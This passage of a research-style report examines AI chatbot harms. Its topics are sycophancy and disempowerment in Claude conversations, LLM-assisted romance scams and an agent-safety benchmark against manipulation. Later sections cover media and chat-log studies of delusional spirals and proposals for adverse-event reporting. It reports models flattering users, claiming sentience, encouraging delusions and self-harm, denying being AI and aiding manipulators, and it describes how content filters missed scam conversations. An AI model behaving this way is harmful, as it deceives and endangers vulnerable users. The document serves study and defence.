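The people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. But the pattern held across topics, so it is not simply due to people enjoying personal conversations more than technical ones. ChatGPT's flattering April 2025 update also did well on user ratings.

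Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training could pass this problem on to a model. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, a program that scores replies according to what people would prefer. The team tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which ones were disempowering. When the team picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, the share of disempowering replies changed little. The preference model sometimes scored disempowering replies above the others, but it did not strongly favour or penalise them overall.

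The published examples make this finding less alarming. In one, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten by 1 p.m. begs the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies advise stopping work to eat. The preference model gave 0.838 to the reply that issued instructions and −0.139 to the one that handed the decision back, which Opus had judged better for the user. Many people would also prefer the instructions. In another example, a divorcing father asks how to handle his crying daughter that night, and the supposedly worse reply also urges him to find a therapist. "Disempowering" here can mean little more than giving a direct answer to someone who asked for one. The researchers add that Opus sometimes judged similar replies differently for no apparent reason. The experiment suggests that this preference model would not correct the problem, but it is only weak evidence that the model rewards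 harm.

### The rise during 2025

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential and all four amplifying factors became more common over the year, increasing sharply around June 2025. Signs of actualised reality distortion reached about 1% of rated conversations in August and then partly declined. Over the whole period, the share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% to 83.6%, so a manager who tracked only that number would have thought the product was improving.

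More of the later conversations concerned sensitive topics such as relationships and mental health. That explains only part of the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about the time of the sharpest rise, but the rates rose gradually over several months instead of jumping at the release. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations become a larger share of those they rate.

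The study can't separate these explanations. It also found that in months with more rated conversations about mental health, a higher share of those conversations had disempowerment potential (a correlation of 0.92). This could mean that users are drawn to such conversations, but any two things that rise over the same fourteen months tend to correlate. The increase is a good reason for Anthropic to measure random samples regularly, but it does not establish that Claude became more harmful.

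### Later work and what is still missing

Each rating covers a single conversation, so the study could not follow a person whose trust in Claude grew over many chats. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that this growth is the main danger. A system that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and pre-launch tests that check only whether a single answer does much harm would miss this. Records of many conversations could also show that a user's reliance is harmless. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) argues that reliance can preserve autonomy if the person chooses the guidance, directs it towards their own goals and evaluates it before acting. For example, someone who asks Claude for a script every day but rewrites each one may still be acting autonomously.

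*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a later Anthropic study, examined roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, with higher rates in conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back against it, compared with 9% where they did not.

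The company then trained newer models on made-up relationship problems based on these patterns. When made to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that other changes to the model may have contributed. It also can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards.

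For a study published on 2 December, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to their usage, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026). Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. However, fewer than a third of the original group answered twice, and people may approach AI differently because they are already doing well. Combining such surveys with the severity ratings, with users' consent, would show whether people in flagged conversations are worse off months later.

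The study is still limited by Anthropic's role in evaluating its own models. *Who's in Charge?* has four authors, two of whom were at Anthropic, and one of those two ran all the experiments. A Claude model also rated the conversations with Claude, so it might have missed problems in replies that it would have written itself. The researchers presented the paper at ICML, a major machine learning conference, but peer reviewers do not check the private conversations behind a paper. The team did publish its rating instructions, so another provider could apply the same scales to its own users' conversations.

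No outside team seems to have repeated the measurements. Researchers can use public collections of chats, but Huang and colleagues note that the one they used may not reflect newer models or habits. In August, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) described a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations and analysed the aggregate results. The groups could ask questions that Anthropic might not have asked, but they still relied on the company to draw the sample and run the software. To check the severity ratings, an auditor could start with conversations that users had shared through the feedback buttons, if those users gave permission.

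## Romance scams that use language models

Romance scams differ from the cases so far because the person at risk is not the one using the AI. The scammer uses a language model to help write affectionate messages to the victim, who thinks a person wrote them and has no reason to complain to the model's provider. Unlike a companion character that says it is human, the model may do nothing that looks improper. It might only translate a compliment or make a sentence sound warmer.

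### How the scams work

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It studies "romance-baiting", in which scammers build a friendship or romance over weeks or months and then steer the victim into a fake investment. The paper calls the three stages of the scam Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. In the Line, they win the trust of the rest by sending frequent personal messages as an invented, usually wealthy character. In the Sinker, senior staff take over, show the victim false profits, press for larger sums and invent fees when the victim tries to withdraw money.

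Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the people typing the messages are trafficking victims who work under threat of violence. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers interviewed five scam victims and 145 insiders: 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior roles, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

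From late 2024, the interviews also covered AI. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Some compounds were testing automated greetings. None of the insiders described a model running the whole Line stage alone, and they said trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models.

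The team found its interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so 34 out of 34 doesn't mean that every scam operation uses ChatGPT. The study's summary also states that 87% of scam labour consists of easily automated conversational tasks. That figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of staff worked on the first two stages. Other operations may divide the work differently.

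### Whether people trust a machine more

Gressel and colleagues also simulated the Line stage. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing both were human. One was a person from the lead researcher's university who had six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that made small typing errors, paused before answering and denied being an AI.

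Overall, participants trusted the program more than the human (p = 0.007; chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). The gap was clear for emotional trust and felt connection, but not for reliability. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of participants (roughly ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (roughly four).

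The experiment shows that a model can pass as a person for a week and gain people's trust, even though the participants were probably more comfortable with technology than many victims. It doesn't show that a model would outdo an experienced scammer, because the human partners had no such experience. They recommended a puzzle app while the model recommended a productivity app, which may have appealed to more people. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled also dropped out.

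After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, which could explain why the signs seemed obvious afterwards, but not why nearly everyone picked the right partner. The messages evidently contained clues that people could use once they knew to look. Real victims have a harder task because nobody tells them that a machine is involved.

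### What the safeguards missed

The team then tested whether a model would disclose that it was an AI when asked. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the program's instructions and asked each model five direct questions, twenty times each. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 answers. Those models are now old, but in the test by Huang and colleagues, newer models also often failed to disclose that they were AI.

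The researchers generated 250 artificial conversations of each of four types to test content filters. They counted a conversation as flagged if at least one message triggered the filter.

| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
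| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers report a detection rate of 0.0% rather than 18.8% because every flag on a romance-baiting conversation was for the wrong reason. For example, OpenAI's filter labelled an affectionate joke about awkwardness as harassment. Each romance conversation had 210 to 350 messages, which gave the filters many chances to make such a mistake.

This is weaker evidence about detection in general. OpenAI's and Google's tools look for abusive language, not fraud, and they missed every tax scam too. All three filters checked messages one at a time, and the conversations stopped before anyone asked for money. Gressel and colleagues recommend a detector that follows the whole conversation and looks for rapid intimacy followed by a turn to finance, but they did not test one. Such a detector would fail if a human took over before the turn to finance, as the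 insiders said happens, because the model's provider would see only the friendly part of the conversation.

### A test for agents that help manipulators

*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tests whether an AI agent, a model that can also use tools and carry out tasks, would help someone manipulate another person. Its benchmark has 110 prompts, half from would-be manipulators and half from possible victims. One manipulator asks for help to "make an urgent money request feel emotionally reasonable". One possible victim asks whether it is safe to move to a private app, as an online contact keeps suggesting. A good agent refuses the manipulator and advises the victim, so an agent that refused every question about secrecy or dependence would do badly.

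The researchers tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on the small open model Llama 3.2 with simulated tools. GPT-4o-mini judged that the agent gave harmful help on 38 of the 55 manipulators' prompts (69%) and 1 of the 55 victims' prompts. With a general instruction to be safe, the agent still gave harmful help on 33 of the manipulators' prompts.

The proposed safeguard, a "gate", checks each draft answer before the user sees it. If the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores the draft as clearly harmful or finds a listed tactic, such as isolating someone, the gate replaces the draft with a short refusal and a suggestion to communicate respectfully. Harmful answers fell to zero with the gate, but this was almost guaranteed because GPT-4o-mini also judged the results.

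A second judge, GPT-5.4, also found no harmful answers after gating, which is better evidence. Its other results suggest that the simple safety instruction may work better than the headline figures imply. Tan and colleagues label these results as being for manipulators' prompts, but some of the percentages are impossible for a set of 55 prompts and fit all 110. If the results do cover all 110, GPT-5.4 found 40 harmful answers without protection and 20 with the safety instruction, while GPT-4o-mini found 39 and 34.

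In the main test, the researchers gave the gate labels showing which prompts came from manipulators, which a deployed system would not have. When they removed the labels, the gate blocked answers to 38 manipulators and one victim. One wrongly blocked answer in 55 is a low rate, but this victim needed the advice. They had asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that no one else understood them.

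People also found it hard to agree on what counted as harmful help. Three annotators labelled 60 answers and agreed in 81% of comparisons, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.49. This measure corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

The benchmark's manipulators also state their intentions more openly than real ones need to. The compound workers mostly asked ChatGPT for translation and better wording, and a request to make a Spanish message sound affectionate contains almost nothing for a gate to block. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate on an agent's stored memories or tool use, although these might show that the same user was courting twenty people.

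### Who can see the fraud

Responsibility for detection is split because each party sees a different part of the scam.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, drafts and one account writing as several people | The payments, or whether anyone sent the drafts |
| Social network or dating site | New accounts, mass first messages and users' complaints | The conversation after it moves elsewhere |
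| Encrypted messaging service | Account details, contact patterns and users' complaints | The text of the messages |
| Bank or cryptocurrency exchange | Amounts, recipients and earlier complaints about them | The relationship behind the payment |
| Victim | The whole conversation and every payment they make | Who or what is writing |
| Family and friends | Secrecy, a partner nobody has met or sudden money trouble | The messages, unless the victim shares them |

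Social networks often have the first opportunity to detect a romance scam. In *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission reports that nearly 60% of people who lost money to a romance scam in 2025 said it began on social media. Scammers then encourage promising targets to move to an encrypted app, where the social network can no longer see the conversation.

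The model provider could notice a scam while the messages are being drafted, but it would have to distinguish scammers from people who want help with dating. Many of the people in Anthropic's study who had Claude write their romantic messages probably had honest intentions. An account that wrote to many recipients under different names would be more suspicious than one that asked for a lot of affectionate messages. A scammer can avoid this monitoring by running an open model on their own computer.

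Banks see the fraud late, but they can question a payment without knowing who wrote the messages. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, bank payments accounted for the largest reported losses across all types of fraud, followed by cryptocurrency. A relative may notice something is wrong before the bank does. The State of Connecticut's *Romance Scams* advises people who feel pressured for money to ask a trusted friend or family member for an opinion.

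### Reporting channels and official losses

Connecticut tells victims to contact their bank or payment company immediately. They should then report the fraud to the FTC and to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), and report the profile to the site where they met the scammer. Reporting quickly is important because the FBI uses payment details from new complaints to try to recover the money.

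The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 23,159 complaints of confidence or romance fraud, with losses of $929 million, including $584 million reported by people aged 60 or over. The category also includes scams in which someone poses as a grandchild in trouble. But each complaint has only one crime type, so a romance that led to a fake investment may be counted under investment fraud, where losses were $8.6 billion. The $929 million could therefore leave out much of the fraud that Gressel and colleagues studied.

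The FTC (2026) reports that romance scam losses rose 22% in 2025, to "$1.48 million". It must mean billion, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives FTC losses of $1.16 billion from 55,604 reports for the first nine months alone. The FTC says its total "comes to" $2,020 per person, but the average for those nine months was about $20,900 per report. The $2,020 is presumably a median, with some very large losses raising the average. The FTC also collects reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count some losses twice. In Australia, romance scam losses reported to the National Anti-Scam Centre's Scamwatch service rose 21.8% in 2025, to A$28.6 million.

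All these figures cover only what victims report. PPC Land (2026) cites a 2021 study, used by the FTC, that put the reporting rate for mass-market fraud at 4.8%.

### What the forms do to the figures on AI

The FBI complaint form has questions about the victim, the payments, the suspect and the incident, but none about AI. *Report Fraud to the FTC* (2026), a guide to the FTC form from the Justice Department's Office for Victims of Crime, lists names, phone numbers, dates, payments and a comments box, and does not mention AI either. Victims have to think of mentioning AI themselves.

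The FBI published its first separate figures for AI in 2025. It labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information reported refers to AI. The label applied to 626 of the romance complaints (2.7%) and $19 million of the losses (2.0%). The annual report describes these as losses with "a likely AI-nexus", which is a stronger claim than the definition supports.

The label leaves out victims who never suspected a machine, and most of Gressel's participants didn't suspect one until the end. It can also include people who wrongly guessed that AI was involved, or an investment scam that only advertised a fake AI trading program. So 2.7% is the share of complaints that mention AI. The true share of romance scams that use it could be far higher, and is if the 34 insiders are at all typical.

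Larger estimates can have the same problem. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) put the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million for all AI-related complaints. The group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. Multiplying by seven may correct for people who don't report fraud, but not for those who report it without mentioning AI.

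Adding a question to the form about whether the scammer used AI would help only a little, because many victims would have to guess. The question should let them answer "don't know" and ask what made them suspect AI. The conversation would be more useful, but neither form accepts attachments. The Office for Victims of Crime's *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026) advises against extensive detail about the scam "narrative", because payment and contact details are most important. That advice makes sense for tracing money, but it leaves out evidence that could show how the scammer used AI.

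The FBI tells victims on its form to keep their original documents. If a victim saves the chat, investigators could compare it with drafts on a seized computer or, with legal authority, in a model provider's logs. A match would show that a model had written the messages, which the victim could not have known.

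## Clinical case reports, press reports and incident databases

Psychological harm is harder to trace than money lost to a scam. The most severe cases linked to chatbots became known because relatives found the conversations, journalists wrote about them or psychiatrists heard about them from patients. *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes three of these cases. The parents of a 16-year-old in California alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. A 76-year-old man never came home from a trip to New York to "visit" an AI persona developed by Meta. A father of three became convinced that he had discovered a major threat to Canada's national security.

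*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report in which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their mostly negative experiences of patients' chatbot use. Al-Sibai's *Harm Induction* describes how the psychiatrist Allen Frances and the student Luciana Ramos searched academic databases and news articles for terms such as "chatbot adverse events" and found reports of harm involving more than two dozen chatbots. Such a search can identify harms worth studying, but it can't show how common they are, because it would find complaints about almost any product with millions of users.

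### Thirty-six cases in the news

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, examined the press coverage more systematically. They searched Google News for combinations of terms such as "AI chatbot" and "psychosis", and screened the first 100 results of each search. From 214 articles, they kept 71 that described a specific case of someone's mental health worsening around the time they used a chatbot. These articles covered 36 cases. Two coders recorded the person's age, the product, the outcome, the evidence and the wording used about causes. They did not check these details against medical or court records, because they were studying the coverage rather than the events.

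| What the articles reported | Articles, out of those with the detail coded |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT was the product | 51 of 71 |
| Character.AI was the product | 10 of 71 |
| The person died by suicide | 35 of 61 |
| The person went to a psychiatric hospital | 12 of 61 |
| The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 |
| The main evidence was a police or medical record | 1 of 61 |
| There was a lawsuit | 42 of 45 |
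| There might be another explanation | 4 of 71 |

The review's abstract presents the suicide figure as a share of cases, but it is a share of articles. If ten newspapers covered the same death, it was counted ten times. The figures therefore can't show how many of the 36 people died or how dangerous chatbots are.

Lawsuits probably explain much of the pattern. As Chung and colleagues point out, a lawsuit gives journalists a story, named opponents and documents to quote, and families are more likely to sue over a death than over a period of distress. This could also explain why 19 of 21 articles about minors involved a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults aged 18 to 64.

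The articles usually described the chatbot's role as "alleged", and only five said outright that it had caused the harm. The reviewers had expected many more to overstate the evidence for causation. A more serious problem was that the articles rarely mentioned other explanations, and more than half did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness.

The search covered articles from November 2022 onward, but all those included in the review were published between September 2025 and January 2026. Google News probably ranked recent stories first, so the review can't show whether such cases have become more common.

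### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analyses the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers obtained some logs through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, 81% of them with GPT-4o. Some participants had already appeared in the press, so the study and the media review may include some of the same people.

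The team drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots wrote, such as a user expressing a delusional belief or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to each message, with the three previous messages as context. On a test set of 560 judgements, the model's output matched the human majority 78% of the time.

By this count, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. The chatbots often encouraged them, attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of chatbot messages. One person who began by writing fiction with the chatbot came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

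These percentages are rough. Two researchers checked all 133 user messages that the model had flagged for violent thoughts and found that only 82 were flagged correctly. They also found that 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts were correct. They did not check every flag for the other codes.

Chatbots usually replied sympathetically to users' suicidal messages, but they discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after only 56% of them. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%, or roughly seven messages. The paper's text gives 17% as the rate at which chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, but a chart gives 33.3%. The chart also gives 16.7% as the rate at which they discouraged violence, so the 17% in the text may be that figure, rounded and mislabeled.

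After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. When either side sent a romantic message, more than twice as many messages tended to follow. The chatbot's affection might have kept people talking, but people who were already attached might also have written more romantic messages and more messages in general.

The study has no comparison group. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, and they warn that many of the codes also fit ordinary conversations. Finding out which behaviours are specific to delusional spirals would require applying the codes to the logs of equally heavy users who stayed well. For these 19 cases, the logs are still much better evidence than a news story, because they show how the beliefs developed and what the chatbot wrote in response.

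### Why "AI psychosis" is a disputed label

The press often calls such cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis can include hallucinations and disorganised thinking, but *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) reports that accounts of these cases mention them far less often than delusions. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom instead of a diagnosis.

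The label also suggests that the AI caused the illness, when the illness may have come first. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly and feel that ordinary events have a hidden meaning. They can discuss this with a chatbot at any hour of the night, so they use it more and more. A doctor who meets them a month later learns of weeks of heavy use followed by a breakdown, although the illness led to that use. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this order of events plausible, and add that the chatbot could then make the illness worse.

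In one reported case, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat log showed the chatbot encouraging the belief and reassuring her that she was not crazy. But she was also short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which could have contributed. The log is good evidence that the chatbot reinforced the delusion, but not that she would have stayed well without the chatbot.

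Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports a study that, unlike the press cases, draws on a known number of patients. Doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 of them, or about 1 in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the subject of the delusion in 21%. It rarely set off new symptoms.

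Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. People have long had delusions about the technology of their time, so a delusion about a chatbot does not show that a chatbot was involved.

Of the 28 people with linked psychosis, 24 came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period made up about 57% of the time studied, so an even spread would have been about 16 people. GPT-4o's sycophancy may explain the excess, but chatbot use was also growing, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about it. The 1 in 7,700 figure could be too low because doctors may not always have asked about chatbot use, and a search of medical records finds only what someone wrote down.

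### What incident databases record

An incident database collects events from many places in one searchable list. The two best known for AI differ in how they collect and classify reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news articles automatically and uses AI to classify them. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which lets anyone submit a published report. Human editors review each submission and either add it to an existing incident or list it as a new one.

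The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents* (2025), an entry from the monitor, has an AI-generated summary that covers "multiple reports" of suicide, homicide and psychosis among people who used chatbots for psychological support. According to the explanation of its label, the harms are "directly related to the AI system's use and its outputs". But this conclusion is drawn from news coverage, and neither the summary nor the explanation identifies a person, a model version or a conversation. Someone counting entries would count it as one incident, although it covers several people.

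Incident 505 in the AI Incident Database concerns one Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after talking to a chatbot on Chai, one of the six apps in the study of goodbyes. The entry names Chai as the alleged developer and deployer and links to news reports, which makes it much easier to check than the OECD entry. But the editors rely on what journalists published and have neither the man's medical history nor the provider's records, so they could not establish what role the chatbot played.

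In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework to make such records comparable. It has 29 criteria in eight groups. The right-hand column shows what a report about a companion app could include under each.

| Group in the framework | Example for a companion app |
|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, description, date, place, who is reporting and supporting documents |
| Harm details | Type and severity of the harm, such as lost sleep or a suicide attempt |
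| People and planet | Who was affected, including whether they were a child |
| Economic context | The industry and how widely people use the product |
| Data and input | Whether training data or stored memories played a part |
| AI model | The model behind the character |
| Task and output | What the system was meant to do and what it wrote |
| Other information | Anything else relevant, such as the involvement of a second AI system |

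A member of the public could describe the harm but would usually know little about the data or the model. A useful form would therefore accept incomplete reports and send the technical questions to the provider.

### How reporting works for medicines and devices

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, because rare side effects often appear only after millions of people have taken a drug. Regulators rely on spontaneous reports, which patients, doctors and companies send when they suspect a medicine has harmed someone. A report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and an adverse event. An adverse event is a harmful outcome that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it.

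Medical device manufacturers in the United States must also report malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again, so the regulator can learn of a fault before anyone is hurt. A similar rule for companion apps could cover a character that urged a user to hurt themselves, even if the user ignored it.

Analysts search the reports for signals, which are patterns that deserve investigation. Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports about companion apps.

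| | Distress when leaving | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| All other apps | 240 | 9,360 | 9,600 |

Distress when leaving accounts for 40 of the 400 reports about App A (10%) and 2.5% of those about the other apps, a ratio of 4. Analysts often investigate a ratio of 2 or more if it is based on at least three reports. But a patient, a relative and a doctor may each report the same event. If 25 of the 40 distress reports were duplicates, the remaining 15 would be 4% of App A's 375 reports, and the ratio would fall to 1.6.

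The ratio also doesn't measure risk, because the database doesn't record how many people use App A without trouble. A news story about the app could raise the ratio by prompting more of its users to complain about the same problem.

To judge whether a product caused a particular event, reviewers ask whether the timing fits, whether the problem eased when the person stopped using it and came back when they started again, and whether something else could explain it. They then rate the link on a scale such as the World Health Organization's, which runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely". The case of the woman who believed she could talk to her brother would probably rate no higher than "possible", given her lack of sleep and the stimulant.

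### The case for and against "digital adverse events"

Chatbots have no equivalent system. According to the psychiatrist John Torous, cited in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, researchers have neither a list of the harms from AI nor methods to measure them. As a starting point, the preprint *Digital Adverse Events* proposes defining a digital adverse event as an unintended negative outcome, whether cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychiatric, that is "temporally associated" with using a digital system. This definition covers emotional dependence and social withdrawal as well as delusions, and unlike the term "AI psychosis", it doesn't imply that AI caused the outcome.

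The proposal sorts events by the kind of problem, its presumed mechanism, its severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. The mechanism is the hardest of these to record reliably, because the person recording it has to guess how the harm came about, which the definition was meant to leave open. A form could reduce this problem by recording who proposed the mechanism and on what evidence.

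The definition also requires a negative outcome. If a character begged Mara to stay and she laughed and closed the app, she would not have been harmed. The same message might harm someone else, so a reporting system should accept reports of manipulative behaviour as well as reports of harm, just as the device rules accept reports of malfunctions.

Medicine lets people report a suspicion before anyone can prove it, which is the best argument for copying its reporting system. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised adverse events, including borderline cases that might reveal early warning signs, with independent researchers and health authorities. Chatbots have an advantage over drugs here because the log records exactly what the person received and when.

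The case against is that a chatbot is a much less consistent product than a drug. Two people using the same app can get different characters, memories and model versions. If reports don't record these details, analysts might combine complaints about several products under one name.

Coincidence is a bigger problem for the most popular products. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users died by suicide at roughly the world's average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 81,000 would die this way each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many would have used it shortly before they died. A large number of tragic reports is therefore not evidence of causation, and a regulator would need to compare products or versions to tell whether one was making things worse.

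Rules for medical devices would also miss most of these products, because general assistants and companion apps are rarely sold as treatment. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 recommended responses covering all generative AI, not just tools intended for mental health. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, by four of the researchers who studied the 19 users, recommends independent evaluators, access for outside auditors and mandatory reporting of safety protocols and test results. Some American states and the EU are beginning to require such reports from providers in various forms, and these would complement reports from patients but could not replace them.

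On balance, the medical model seems worth copying for collecting reports and finding signals. It needs one major addition, a requirement to preserve the exact version of the product the person used.

### What doctors can ask

A doctor is well placed to notice harm from a chatbot, but only if the subject comes up. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) offers doctors questions to ask in five areas.

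| Area | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| AI use | Which AI tools do you use, and how often? |
| Why | What needs does AI meet that other resources do not? |
| Attachment | What is it like when you are unable to use AI? |
| Reality and risk | Has AI changed your beliefs or treatment decisions? |
| Effect on functioning | Has AI affected your sleep, work or relationships? |

The questions allow for good effects as well as bad ones. Hudon and colleagues give an example of a useful note, about a patient who spends one to two hours a day with ChatGPT for emotional support, feels understood, doesn't prefer it to people and copes better with anxiety. The next doctor can learn far more from this note than from one that only says "uses ChatGPT".

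AWARE is a teaching aid, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves care. Its designers warn that it does not assess the risk of suicide or violence, which needs a separate, established assessment. To detect manipulation, a doctor could also ask what the chatbot writes when the patient wants to stop chatting. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest reading chat excerpts with the patient, which would help check the answer.

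If many doctors asked such questions and recorded the answers, studies like Vanderbilt's would miss fewer cases. The number of recorded cases would then rise even if chatbots had not become more harmful, so researchers would need to note when doctors started asking them.

### The coalition that met in October 2026

The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announced the results of a meeting of psychologists and civil society leaders at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October. Chatterjee (2026) reported for NPR in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* that lawyers and parents also took part. The psychologist Zak Stein founded the coalition with support from the university, the child advocacy group Fairplay, the Center for Humane Technology and the Human Change Foundation.

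According to SmarterArticles, the participants agreed on seven research areas: mental illness, cognition, social life, emotion and identity, overreliance, how people form beliefs, and child development. They also planned shared research infrastructure and a continually updated literature review. Existing studies are hard to compare because each team invents its own definitions, which better coordination could prevent.

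The coalition also collects cases. Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* notes that people can submit accounts of psychological effects they have seen in themselves or others. Families can therefore report harm without going to a journalist or a lawyer. But the coalition's literature review describes the coalition as an effort to "bridge research and advocacy", and a law firm that sues technology companies took part in the conference. These ties may attract people with bad experiences, so the collected cases, like the app reviews, can't be used to estimate how common harm is. As a non-profit, the coalition also can't force a provider to hand over its records.

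### One report from start to finish

Suppose a public health agency ran a reporting service with that power. In March, Mara tells her doctor that she has been sleeping four hours a night. Since January she has stayed up late talking to her companion character, and she feels that it suffers when she leaves.

Mara files a report that names the app and the character, gives the dates and describes what happened. She attaches an export of her chats, including the one from the night when the character wrote "I'll lie awake until you're back". She agrees to let reviewers read the chats from January onwards, but asks them to remove her sister's name.

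With Mara's permission, her doctor adds a standard sleep questionnaire, her medical history and the answers to the AWARE questions. The history includes a medication she started in January, which can disturb sleep. Four weeks later, the doctor reports that Mara has stopped using the app, still takes the medication and now sleeps six hours.

A nurse at the agency reads Mara's report the day it arrives, to check whether she is in immediate danger. The nurse then finds that Mara's sister has reported the same events and merges the two files. A reviewer classifies the case on the five axes, recording the mechanism as "guilt when leaving, proposed by the user". The agency also orders the provider not to delete or change its records.

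The provider submits its own copy of the chats, the model version, the character's hidden instructions and stored memories of Mara, and any earlier complaints about the character. It must also disclose whether Mara's account was part of a product test. The reviewers compare the two copies of the chats to rule out editing, and send the same goodbye messages to the preserved model version to see how often the guilt trip appears.

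| Claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The character pressured Mara to stay | Two matching copies of the chats | Established |
| The pressure kept her talking | She stayed after 31 of 40 such messages | Suggested, but she might have stayed anyway |
| She suffered harm | The doctor's assessment and the sleep questionnaire | Well supported |
| The app caused the harm | Her sleep improved after she stopped, but she had also started a new medication | Possible |

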